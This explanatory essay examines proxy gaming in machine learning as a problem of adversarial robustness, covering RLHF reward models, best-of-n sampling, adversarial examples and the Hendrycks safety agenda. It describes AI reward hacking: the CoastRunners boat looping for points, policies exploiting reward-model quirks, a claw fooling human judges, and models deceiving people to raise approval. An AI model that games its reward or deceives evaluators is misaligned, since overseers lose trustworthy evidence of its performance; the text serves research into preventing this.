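# Proxy gaming as a problem of adversarial robustness

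## What are a proxy, a reward model and an adversarial example?

Proxy gaming, or reward hacking, means raising a score in ways that do not serve its purpose. It is an old problem in public administration, and it has become a central one in machine learning because engineers train AI systems to score well on a chosen measure. The *true objective* is what the designers or users want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for it.

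In 2021, an agenda for machine learning safety research proposed treating proxy gaming as a problem of adversarial robustness, and some researchers have done so since. In this view, the proxy contains errors and a strong optimizer finds them, so the proxy has to stay correct even on inputs selected to break it. The idea joins research on training AI systems from human judgments with research on fooling image classifiers.

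### A proxy in a hospital

In 2009 the New Zealand government set a target for hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency department patients within six hours. The true objective was prompt care in departments that were not overcrowded, and the proxy was the recorded length of stay.

Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, examined records from four hospitals and found gaming at all of them. Staff "stopped the clock", recording patients as finished while they were still in the department, or moved patients who were close to the limit into a short-stay unit where the clock no longer ran. Without gaming, about one in ten patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes would be expected to have stayed exactly 360 minutes, the limit, but at one hospital the share reached 24% in 2011.

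The target also led to real improvements in how the hospitals worked. The share of patients within the limit rose at all four hospitals, partly because of these improvements, and at one it rose from 55.5% to 97.8%. Gaming grew mostly after the hospitals had made the improvements.

This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law doesn't cover how a measure fails or how quickly. In New Zealand, nobody independently checked the recorded times, so changing the record was often easier than speeding up the care.

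### From human comparisons to a reward model

Some objectives are easy to write down. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that in chess, a designer can assign 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to every other position. Nobody has a formula like that for a good summary or a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead learns the score from people's judgments.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the better clip in each pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach the robot a backflip, a behavior for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

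In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) later trained language models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. Their procedure is a good example to work through.

The researchers first had labelers read a post with two summaries and pick the better one. The published dataset contains more than 64,000 of these choices. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the task itself involves a fair amount of disagreement.

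Next they fitted a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. No one tells the network what the number should be. It only has to predict the human choices, through a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

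The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 1. The difference is 2, e^(−2) is about 0.135, and 1/(1 + 0.135) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 4 gives about 98%.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the actual choice. With a gap of 2, the penalty is about 0.13 if the labeler chose A and about 2.13 if the labeler chose B, so confident mistakes change the network most.

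Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. As with Elo ratings, only the differences between scores are meaningful, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on deep learning theory, therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

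### Training against the score

The last step trains the *policy*, the model that writes an answer to each prompt. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. This repeats many times without a person judging each summary.

Training with a reward model works up to a point. Labelers preferred the summaries of a smaller model that Stiennon and colleagues trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

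Most RLHF systems also put a brake on the policy. Stiennon and colleagues trained on the following reward, where x is the post and y the summary:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy in training gives the summary, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model would write a stock summary one time in a hundred and the policy now writes it half the time, the ratio is 50, its natural logarithm is about 3.9, and the penalty lowers the summary's reward by about 3.9β.

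The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the *KL divergence* from the starting model. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the policy moves away. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this kind.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for penalizing the policy when it drifts from the model it started as. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer, and it keeps the summaries close to those the reward model saw in training. The second reason matters because the reward model learned from a particular collection of summaries, and its scores on very different text may be of little use.

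Such a proxy can go wrong in two places. The first is the human judgments. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that labelers may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. In the summarization work, length explained about a third of the larger feedback-trained model's advantage over its imitation-trained counterpart.

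The reward model, a network that imitates labelers' judgments, is another proxy. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens (words or fragments of words) because a quirk of the reward model's training gave those tokens high scores, though no labeler asked for them. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a lecture from the same course, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", which seems about right.

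### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to raise a score is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n answers from a model, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. Unlike reinforcement learning, which is more complicated, it does not change the model.

Even best-of-n selection puts real pressure on the proxy. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a quirk that the reward model overrates so badly that the answer beats every good one. A spot check of random answers would probably make the reward model look excellent. But the chance that at least one answer has the quirk is 63% among 100 draws and over 99% among 500, and whenever such an answer turns up, best-of-n selects it. The reward model is as accurate as before, but choosing the highest-scoring of many answers favors the ones it overrates.

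The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting model is at most log n − 1 + 1/n, a bound that *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) lists among known results. The bound is about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning typically moves a policy much further. Because KL divergence applies to both methods, researchers can use it to compare how hard each has optimized a proxy, and they have used it to chart where the true objective stops rising.

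### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input chosen by search to make a model err. In computer vision, an image classifier is a network that takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a label such as "panda". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that they could make such a network mislabel a picture by changing it in a way people could hardly see. They found the change by searching for the small alteration that most increased the network's error.

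Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed how to find adversarial examples with very little computation. Their attack uses calculus to determine whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the classifier's error, then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction. A shift of 0.007 per pixel value, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a picture.

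Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a small change can matter because its effects add up across pixels. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average magnitude m and each pixel moves by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by ε·m·n. This total grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes visibly.

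Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out, and training on it gives little protection against adversarial examples. In experiments on handwritten digits, a network with ordinary training misread 89.4% of adversarial examples, while networks trained on randomly perturbed digits misread 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. *Adversarial training* generates inputs that fool the current network, attaches the correct labels and trains the network on them. It reduced the error rate to 17.9%. When the adversarially trained network did misread an example, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

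These attacks usually limit how much the input may change. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could replace the panda with a photograph of a bus, and "bus" would then be the right answer. A small enough change leaves the correct label the same, which makes adversarial training easier because each altered picture can keep the original's label and no person has to look at it.

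Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole contest as one problem. Let L be the classifier's error, θ its internal settings, x a picture, y its correct label and δ a change from the set S of allowed changes. The task is then to

choose θ to minimize the average, over pictures, of the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) for any δ in S

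The inner part is the attack, which finds the largest error, and the outer part is the defense, which trains the network on what the attack finds. *Adversarial robustness* is the ability to stay correct on such inputs. This formulation covers only a stated set of changes, S, so a network that resists every change in S may still fail on a change outside it. Against the strongest attacks within S that Mądry and colleagues tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46% on small color photographs.

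### Two searches

RLHF resembles an adversarial attack on a classifier. The attack searches over pictures for one that gets the wrong label. RLHF searches over answers for ones that get a high score, and some of those answers will score high because the reward model is wrong about them. In both cases, an optimizer searches for inputs on which a network's output is wrong in a chosen direction, which is away from the correct label for the classifier and upward for the reward model. This can happen in RLHF without anyone intending harm, because training rewards errors that raise the score.

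The early remedies were also similar. Goodfellow and colleagues kept generating new adversarial examples against the latest version of their classifier. Christiano and colleagues kept sending clips of the current policy's behavior to human judges during training and found that this stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

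## Where did the robustness framing come from, and what does it claim?

For years before the 2021 agenda, researchers had compared reward hacking with fooling a classifier. They mostly treated adversarial examples as one of several causes of reward hacking.

### Before the agenda

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists six causes of reward hacking and discusses adversarial examples under one of them. Some goals are so abstract that designers may need a neural network to recognize whether an agent has met them, and the agent could then earn reward from an input that fools the network.

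Goodhart's law is a separate entry. A cleaning robot that uses more bleach has usually cleaned more of the office, so a designer might reward it for using bleach. The robot could then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. The reward would be flawed even if the robot's bleach meter were accurate.

The paper also sketches ten remedies. One is adversarial training for learned rewards, with the warning that it "can only address a subset of these potential problems". Another goes further by making the reward function itself an agent, which looks for situations that the trained system rates highly and a person rates poorly. A reward function is normally fixed, and a capable agent can probe it for weaknesses indefinitely. However, the reward agent would have to be more powerful, in some sense, than the system it checks.

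A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) distinguished problems of *robustness* from problems of *specification* more sharply. The paper introduced a set of small grid worlds, each with a reward function, R, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance function, R*, which measures what the designers want. The problem is one of specification if R and R* differ, and one of robustness if they are the same. In a robustness problem, the agent has the right goal but may fail to reach it, for instance because conditions have changed since training.

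In one specification problem, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. On the shorter route, the agent has to push a box into a spot from which it can't be pushed back. R ignores the box, while R* takes off 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Leike and colleagues tested two learning algorithms. With some tuning, both became good at raising R but did poorly on R* in the specification problems. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm has a way to handle a wrong reward.

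Leike and colleagues classified reward gaming as a specification problem and adversaries as a robustness problem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), also from DeepMind, linked the two. It describes reward gaming as exploiting a misspecified reward function and names adversarial inputs to the reward model as one possible source.

The 2018 paper also notes that such attacks are limited because an agent has to bring about the fooling input through its own actions, while an attacker can often feed an image classifier any picture. (This limit matters much less for a language model, because the reward model reads whatever text the policy writes.) The paper argues that a better reward model would, in principle, solve reward gaming. It treats *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward, as a separate problem.

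### The 2021 agenda

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) turned the comparison into a research program. The paper divides machine learning (ML) safety into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. It covers proxy gaming under alignment, in a section on brittle proxies, but the main remedy it proposes comes from robustness.

Suppose one neural network learns a utility function, which scores how good an outcome is, and a second network must maximize that score. The second network then has an incentive to find and exploit errors in the first, much as an attacker does with adversarial examples. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that researchers should make learned reward functions adversarially robust and regularly test them for loopholes.

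They want defenses against slight changes to an input, but also against changes that people can see and attacks that nobody has described in advance. Their example is malware, which doesn't need to resemble a harmless program as long as it gets past the detector. Similarly, a policy can write any answer that scores well.

This breadth makes labeling harder. A slightly altered picture can keep the original's label, but an unusual answer from a policy has no earlier label to reuse, so somebody has to judge how good it is. The hardened proxy will be no better than those judgments.

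The agenda's second remedy for gaming is monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of proxies that measure human approval, which a model can raise by deceiving people. Operators could use *anomaly detectors*, programs that flag unusual behavior, to decide when to step in or stop the agent. Research on honest models could make deception rarer, and other systems could check statements that people have no time to verify.

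Robustness is also only part of what the 2021 authors propose for bad objectives, and they do not treat a lack of it as a proxy's only possible fault. Under *value learning*, they observe that clicks and watch time are easy to measure but leave out things like wellbeing, and they call for better approximations of what people value. Under *value clarification*, they argue that people's values change as they confront new ethical questions, and that philosophical analysis will have to correct "structural faults in our proxies".

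The agenda deliberately says little about catastrophe. Its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, now directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he and a co-author explain that the agenda was meant for an academic audience, much of which would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (the risk of permanently destroying humanity's potential). The post revisits many of the same problems with that risk in view.

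Adversarial robustness suited this audience because many machine learning researchers already worked on it, and the post calls its problems "shovel-ready". It also met the authors' requirement that safety research avoid making AI more capable in general, since nearly all robustness methods for vision do not improve ordinary accuracy. Learning what users prefer meets that requirement less well, because users tend to prefer smarter models. These reasons don't bear on whether the framing is correct, but they may help explain why the authors chose robustness when other researchers were collecting more human feedback.

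### From a remedy to a guarantee

Hendrycks and Mazeika expanded the claim in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). The paper considers one AI system that encodes a proxy for human values and another that tries to score well on it. The second system can exploit a weak proxy, but if gaming the proxy becomes hard enough, that system "can be impelled to optimize the objective correctly".

The paper argues that defenders can rarely remove every weakness from a system, but each one they remove makes an attack harder, and an attacker may behave better instead if attacking becomes hard enough. For a proxy, the hope is that doing the task properly becomes the easiest way to get a high score. In its strongest statement, the paper takes this reasoning to its limit and claims that a human value function that is "fully adversarially robust should be safe to optimize". The forum post contains the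 same sentence.

There are really three claims here:

- **The diagnosis:** proxy gaming happens because an optimizer finds errors in a learned proxy.
- **The remedy:** researchers should harden the proxy against such optimizers.
- **The sufficiency claim:** a fully robust proxy for human values is safe to optimize.

Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. They might agree with the diagnosis but doubt that hardening is feasible. The forum post itself gives reasons for doubt: as of 2022, no model had reached human-level robustness even on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and adversarial training sharply reduced ordinary accuracy in vision. Someone might also think hardening is well worth doing but reject the sufficiency claim, because a robust proxy could still represent the wrong goal.

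The post lists four criticisms of adversarial robustness research, without endorsing them all: the field concentrates on narrow kinds of image changes, its lessons may not carry over from images to text, its methods reduce capability too much, and two intelligent systems might collude, which would make the proxy's defenses irrelevant. The post discusses faulty objectives elsewhere, as a reason to build models that understand ethics, and Hendrycks and Mazeika likewise count *proxy misspecification* as a separate hazard.

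In a 2023 talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, Hendrycks reclassified proxy gaming from an alignment problem to a robustness problem. Hendrycks said that a policy that optimizes a proxy is "functionally adversarial to that proxy", and that a more robust proxy would lead to less undesirable behavior. Hendrycks suggested studying the problem in experiments where a stronger reward model represents the true objective, and again proposed anomaly detection as a second line of defense.

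*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that hardening proxies matters in practice because AI systems increasingly oversee other AI systems. Yet it also says that philosophers have tried for millennia to describe human values precisely, and that a flawless description is unattainable. If so, nobody will ever be able to test the sufficiency claim in full, though it can still guide work on making proxies more robust.

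### Cobras, grades and a burning boat

The 2021 agenda bases its argument on learned utility functions, but its examples are of people gaming incentives and measures. In the first, a governor of Delhi offers a bounty for dead cobras and, as the story goes, people start breeding cobras to collect it. In others, some students take easier courses to raise their grade averages, and some academics chase citation counts and similar measures but neglect the influence those measures are meant to track.

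The remaining example is an AI agent that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but they also score points by hitting targets along the way. The agent found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, set itself on fire and never finished the race, yet it scored more points than it could have by following the course. This has become the standard example of proxy gaming, and AIhub's *unsolved ml safety problems* (2021), a post presenting the agenda, uses it too.

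In each of these cases, people picked a simple measure that left out something they cared about. None of these proxies is a learned model that makes a mistake. The farmed cobras really were dead, and the game counted the boat's points correctly.

A little algebra makes the difference clear. Let R* be the true objective, as in the gridworlds. Let J be the judgments or rules that the designers want the proxy to reproduce, and let r be the score the proxy actually gives. On a common scale,

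r − R* = (r − J) + (J − R*)

The first bracket is the proxy's error in reproducing the rule. The second is the rule's own error, or *misspecified intent*. Suppose hunters bring in 100 wild cobras. The city pays 100 bounties and has 100 fewer snakes. If breeders bring in 100 farmed cobras, the city again pays 100 bounties but has no fewer snakes. The first bracket is zero both times. In the second case, the whole gap of 100 comes from the rule, so training a better cobra inspector wouldn't reduce it.

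The two kinds of error can also occur together. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat killed but asked only for the tail as proof. In his 2025 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks describes two ways residents exploited this. Some cut off a rat's tail and let the animal go, so the city paid for a kill that never happened. Demanding the whole carcass, a fair analogy for hardening a proxy, would have stopped that. Other residents bred rats for the bounty. A carcass rule would not have stopped them, because they could have handed in the carcasses of the rats they bred.

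According to a theory summarized in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, proxy failure needs two conditions: someone rewards agents for their score on a proxy, and there are enough ways to raise the score that don't serve the goal. It does not depend on measurement errors. Lincoln Electric once paid typists a bonus based on each day's keystrokes, and some apparently spent their lunch breaks pressing a single key over and over, though the keystroke count may well have been accurate.

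So the agenda's examples support the broad point that optimizers exploit proxies, but give little support to the narrower diagnosis. The reward model that Lambert describes fits that diagnosis better, because it gave high scores to rare tokens although no labeler had asked for them. The first bracket is large in that case, and adversarial training is aimed at that kind of error.

The sufficiency claim depends on the same distinction. "Fully robust" could mean that the proxy reproduces its designers' judgments on every input an optimizer might find. The first bracket is then zero everywhere but the second is unchanged, so the proxy is safe to optimize only if the judgments were sound. The phrase could also mean that the proxy agrees with human values on every such input, which makes both brackets zero. The claim is then nearly true by definition, but "robustness" now includes the whole problem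 of working out what people value. Hendrycks and Mazeika write of a "human value function", which suggests the second reading. Adversarial training experiments in the agenda's tradition mostly address the first.

The textbook discusses proxy gaming in its section on robustness, but it describes three kinds of defect in proxies, and most of them don't involve adversarial inputs. *Structural errors* arise when a measure leaves out something people value. YouTube's watch time had this defect, and creators used misleading titles and increasingly extreme videos to hold viewers. *Limits to supervision* arise when the judge sees too little, has too little time or is unreliable, including when the judge is a neural network that is too small or has had too little training. *Lack of adaptivity* means that a proxy stays fixed while the systems it scores find new ways to game it.

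Hendrycks also argues there that machine learning models may one day represent the full range of human values well, and that the reliability of proxies would then depend largely on how well they resist adversarial attack. This conditional claim is more defensible than the diagnosis because it allows that, until then, some proxies fail for other reasons.

### Why the filing matters

The DeepMind and Hendrycks classifications conflict less than they seem to, because they apply "robustness" to different systems. Leike and colleagues ask whether the agent performs well when its reward is correct, while Hendrycks asks whether the proxy stays correct as an agent optimizes it. When a reward model scores an unusual answer too highly, the policy has a specification problem because its reward is wrong, and the reward model has a robustness problem because an unusual input caused the error. When the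 proxy is a hand-written rule, like the boat's score, the specification problem remains, but there is no neural network to make such an error.

Still, the label affects what people try. Someone who treats gaming as a robustness failure will attack the reward model, add the successful attacks to its training data and measure how many errors remain. Much of this approach's appeal is that it gives a clear score to improve. Someone who treats gaming as a specification failure will question the reward itself. Leike and colleagues describe one approach in which the agent treats its stated reward as evidence about what the designers want and acts cautiously where that evidence is ambiguous. The reward model could stay the same under this approach.

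The specification label is still used. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) keeps the distinction between R and R* and puts language models into the old gridworlds, including a small boat race. In one charted run, GPT-5-Mini went steadily around the track instead of looping for points. But this is weak evidence about gaming during training, since the prompt described neither the goal nor the reward.

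Defenders of the robustness framing can reasonably reply that an attack on a proxy can uncover a bad rule as well as a bad network, provided that the person judging the results knows what the rule was for. The reward agent that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed would look for behavior that scores well but that people dislike, and a boat circling while on fire would stand out at once. The designers could then change the scoring rule. Adversarial testing can therefore reduce the second bracket too, and may be useful well beyond the cases that the diagnosis describes.

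Adversarial training stops working where the judge makes the same mistake as the proxy. The textbook describes a simulated claw that researchers trained to grasp a ball, using people's judgments of video clips. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it had grasped the ball. If the researchers had attacked their reward model and sent the results to the same judges with the same camera angle, the judges would probably have approved the trick again, so a second camera would have helped more than another round of adversarial training.

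## In what sense is a policy in training an adversary?

A policy in training has no plan to fool its reward model, so if it is an adversary, it is an unintentional one. Training reinforces a high score in the same way whether the answer is good or the reward model has overrated it.

Let V(π) be the average true value of the answers that a policy π gives, and P(π) their average proxy score, on a common scale. Then

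P(π) = V(π) + E(π)

where E(π) is the proxy's error on that policy's answers. An attacker would maximize E. Training maximizes the sum, so it raises whichever part is easier to raise. Suppose policy A has a true value of 0.9 and no error, while policy B has a true value of 0.2 and an error of 0.5. An attacker would pick B, but training picks A, because 0.9 beats 0.7. If the flaw were worth 0.8 instead, B would score 1.0 and training would pick it too.

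*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) uses the word "adversary" literally. The paper studies simulators, which are learned models of an environment where engineers train a policy before using it in the real one. It describes the problem as a game in which one player chooses the simulator and the other chooses the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value. It then replaces the simulator with a reward model and calls the policy that maximizes the model's score the adversary that "finds the biggest exploit".

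Calling the policy an adversary slightly overstates the case, since Policy A maximizes the score without exploiting any flaw in the reward model. Ordinary training is a weaker attack than the game assumes, so a reward model that withstands it may still have flaws that a dedicated search would find.

### The optimizer's curse

Training favors whatever scores highest, so it finds errors in the scoring even though no part of it is designed to search for them. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of several options, and each estimate is right on average. If the analyst always takes the option with the highest estimate, the results will tend to fall short of the estimates, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too high.

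Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen option's overestimate averages zero or more. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's, which averages zero.

The effect can be large. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's example of three options, each worth zero, whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54, and the same calculation gives about 3.2 for a thousand.

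But disappointment alone does no damage. If all the estimates are equally noisy in this way, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and its estimate is just too high. Errors that every option shares are also harmless, because only the differences between scores matter. Errors do damage when they affect only some of the options.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme estimates back toward ordinary values. When the estimates are equally noisy and share the same prior, this lowers the winner's estimated value without changing which option wins. It changes the choice only if the analyst knows that some estimates are less reliable than others. For a reward model, that means knowing which answers it scores inaccurately. A wide enough search will probably find answers for which that knowledge is also wrong.

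### The argument for robustness in three inequalities

The robustness framing has a simple mathematical core. Among the policies that training can reach, let π* be the one with the highest true value and π̂ the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose that the proxy score and the true value differ by at most e on every reachable policy. Then

V(π̂) ≥ P(π̂) − e, because the proxy overrates π̂ by at most e

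P(π̂) ≥ P(π*), because π̂ has the highest proxy score

P(π*) ≥ V(π*) − e, because the proxy underrates π* by at most e

Chaining the three gives

V(π̂) ≥ V(π*) − 2e

So the policy with the highest proxy score has a true value at most 2e below that of the best available policy. If e is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 0.1, and it can be that large. Suppose the best policy has a true value of 0.80, another has a true value of 0.70, and both get a proxy score of 0.75. Training may then settle on the worse one.

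As e shrinks to zero, optimizing the proxy becomes as good as optimizing the true objective, which is a simple case of the sufficiency claim. This again holds only if V is the true objective and not just the labelers' judgments.

The proof uses the proxy's error at only two policies:

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ [V(π*) − P(π*)] + [P(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The first bracket is how much the proxy underrates the best policy, and the second is how much it overrates the chosen one. The proxy's errors on every other policy, however large, don't affect the result as long as none of those policies is chosen. But nobody knows in advance which policy will be chosen.

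Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a more general version and point out that overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates. Underestimates do little harm if at least one good option gets a roughly accurate score, but a single badly overrated option can be ranked first. The paper therefore recommends *pessimism*, which means lowering the estimated value of options with little data. This produces more underestimates and fewer overestimates, which is usually a good trade.

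Buckman and colleagues also argue that results close to the worst case will be common when a policy learns from a fixed set of data. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and the data gives little information about most of them, so the estimates will probably overrate some bad policy enough for it to be chosen. They don't prove this, but it fits the overestimation that researchers have widely observed in deep reinforcement learning.

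How robust a reward model needs to be depends on which policies training can reach. Training can reach more policies when the run is longer and the KL penalty is weaker. Adding policies to this set can raise the reward model's largest error on it, but can't lower it. A reward model may therefore be robust enough for one training run and not for another, so it makes little sense to call it robust without saying how much optimization it is robust against.

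### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers can't measure e directly, because they can't check every policy that training might reach. They usually measure a reward model's average error on a sample of answers instead.

In the earlier best-of-n example, one answer in a hundred was flawed. Suppose instead that only one in 10,000 is. The true values of honest answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy scores all of them perfectly. A flawed answer is worth 0, but the proxy gives it 1.1, more than any honest answer can get. The proxy's average error is about 0.0001. A test on 1,000 random answers has a 90% chance of including no flawed answer, in which case the proxy will look perfect.

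| Answers drawn | Chance of picking a flawed answer | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.06 | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 99% | 1.10 | 0.01 |

Best-of-100 works very well here. Best-of-10,000 does worse than picking an answer at random, although the proxy score has gone up at every step.

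Samples of this size are realistic. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) drew up to 60,000 answers in one experiment. Once the policy produces an answer that hits the flaw, reinforcement learning also makes that answer more likely, so later batches tend to contain more such answers, and the effect compounds.

Several theorems show that the problem goes beyond this one example. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider any method that samples answers from a starting model and uses an imperfect reward model to choose among them. They prove that for every such method there are cases in which the loss of true value is at least

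¼ · √(C · ε²)

Here ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the starting model's answers, and C measures how rarely the starting model gives the answers of the better policy used for comparison. If that policy always gives an answer that the starting model gives once in 10,000 tries, C is 10,000. With ε at 0.01, the loss is then at least ¼ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common, and Huang and colleagues note that average squared error may not be the tightest measure.

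*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a result that best-of-n's loss can grow roughly as ε√n. In the rare-flaw example, ε is 0.011, so at n = 10,000, ε√n is 1.1, which is more than the range of honest values. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* also finds an upper limit on best-of-n's loss that grows with the reward model's largest error.

An average can still be informative if the trained policy's answers resemble the ones in the test. For policies trained with a KL penalty, *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives an upper bound on the loss, which is the product of a constant, the variance of the proxy's error on the test answers, and a coverage factor. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an answer's frequency under an optimized policy to its frequency in the test. A policy that always gives the flawed answer gives it 10,000 times as often as the starting model did, so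 the bound can be large even when the variance is tiny.

Average and worst-case error can move in opposite directions. Dann and colleagues compared two ways of building simulators for five control tasks, starting from data with too few difficult situations, such as a robot's foot hitting the ground. One method minimized average error on that data. The other, an adversarial method, searched for the simulator's errors and collected new data where it found them. It cut the error in difficult situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2 on all five tasks.

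On the pendulum task, however, its average error was higher (0.076 against 0.055), while its error in difficult situations was lower (0.081 against 0.178). Anyone who compared only the averages would have chosen the wrong simulator. The adversarial method also had extra data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search. The paper proposes the same approach for reward models but doesn't test it.

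### How the threat differs from an attack on an image classifier

The classic attack on an image classifier makes only small changes to an original input, but a policy has no original input to stay close to.

The nearest equivalent is the KL penalty, which lowers the policy's score as it moves away from the starting model but sets no hard limit on how far it can move. A policy that always gives an answer that the starting model gave once in 10,000 tries has a KL divergence of ln 10,000, or about 9.2, from that model. A penalty of strength β then subtracts 9.2β from the score, so the policy still gains by exploiting a flaw that raises the score by more than this.

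Attackers and policies in training also exploit different errors. An attacker who wants a classifier to fail can often count any wrong label as a success. A policy gains only from overestimates, and only if they are large enough for the overrated answers to compete with good honest ones. Underestimates do harm that is harder to notice, since the policy may never learn to give the good answers that the reward model underrates.

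Many attacks on images use the network's internal calculations. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the scores, so it gets less information from each query, but it makes an enormous number of queries. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it may be practical to defend a private system against attackers who can query it only a limited number of times. This defense isn't available to a reward model, because it has to score the policy's answers throughout training. A training run that scores 1,000 answers at each of 5,000 steps makes five million queries.

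A single policy also has to answer many prompts, whereas someone attacking an image classifier may need only one image to work. Training should therefore favor exploiting flaws that raise the score across many prompts, such as a reward model's bias toward long answers, over finding a strange string that raises it on only one. The resulting errors are probably more damaging but also easier to notice.

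In other respects the developer is better placed than the owner of a classifier under attack. The developer runs the "attack", can read the policy's answers, and can stop training at any point to retrain the reward model. An outside attacker chooses when to attack and can keep the method secret.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses "adversarial" in a narrower sense. It distinguishes four ways optimization breaks the link between a proxy and a goal.

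A *regressional* effect occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise. This is essentially the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate usually isn't the best player.

An *extremal* effect occurs when optimization pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. Someone who had learned from calmer days how readings relate to damage would underestimate the damage in such winds.

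A *causal* effect occurs when someone acts on the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, if grades are the proxy and learning is the goal, a teacher can raise the recorded grades without the students learning any more.

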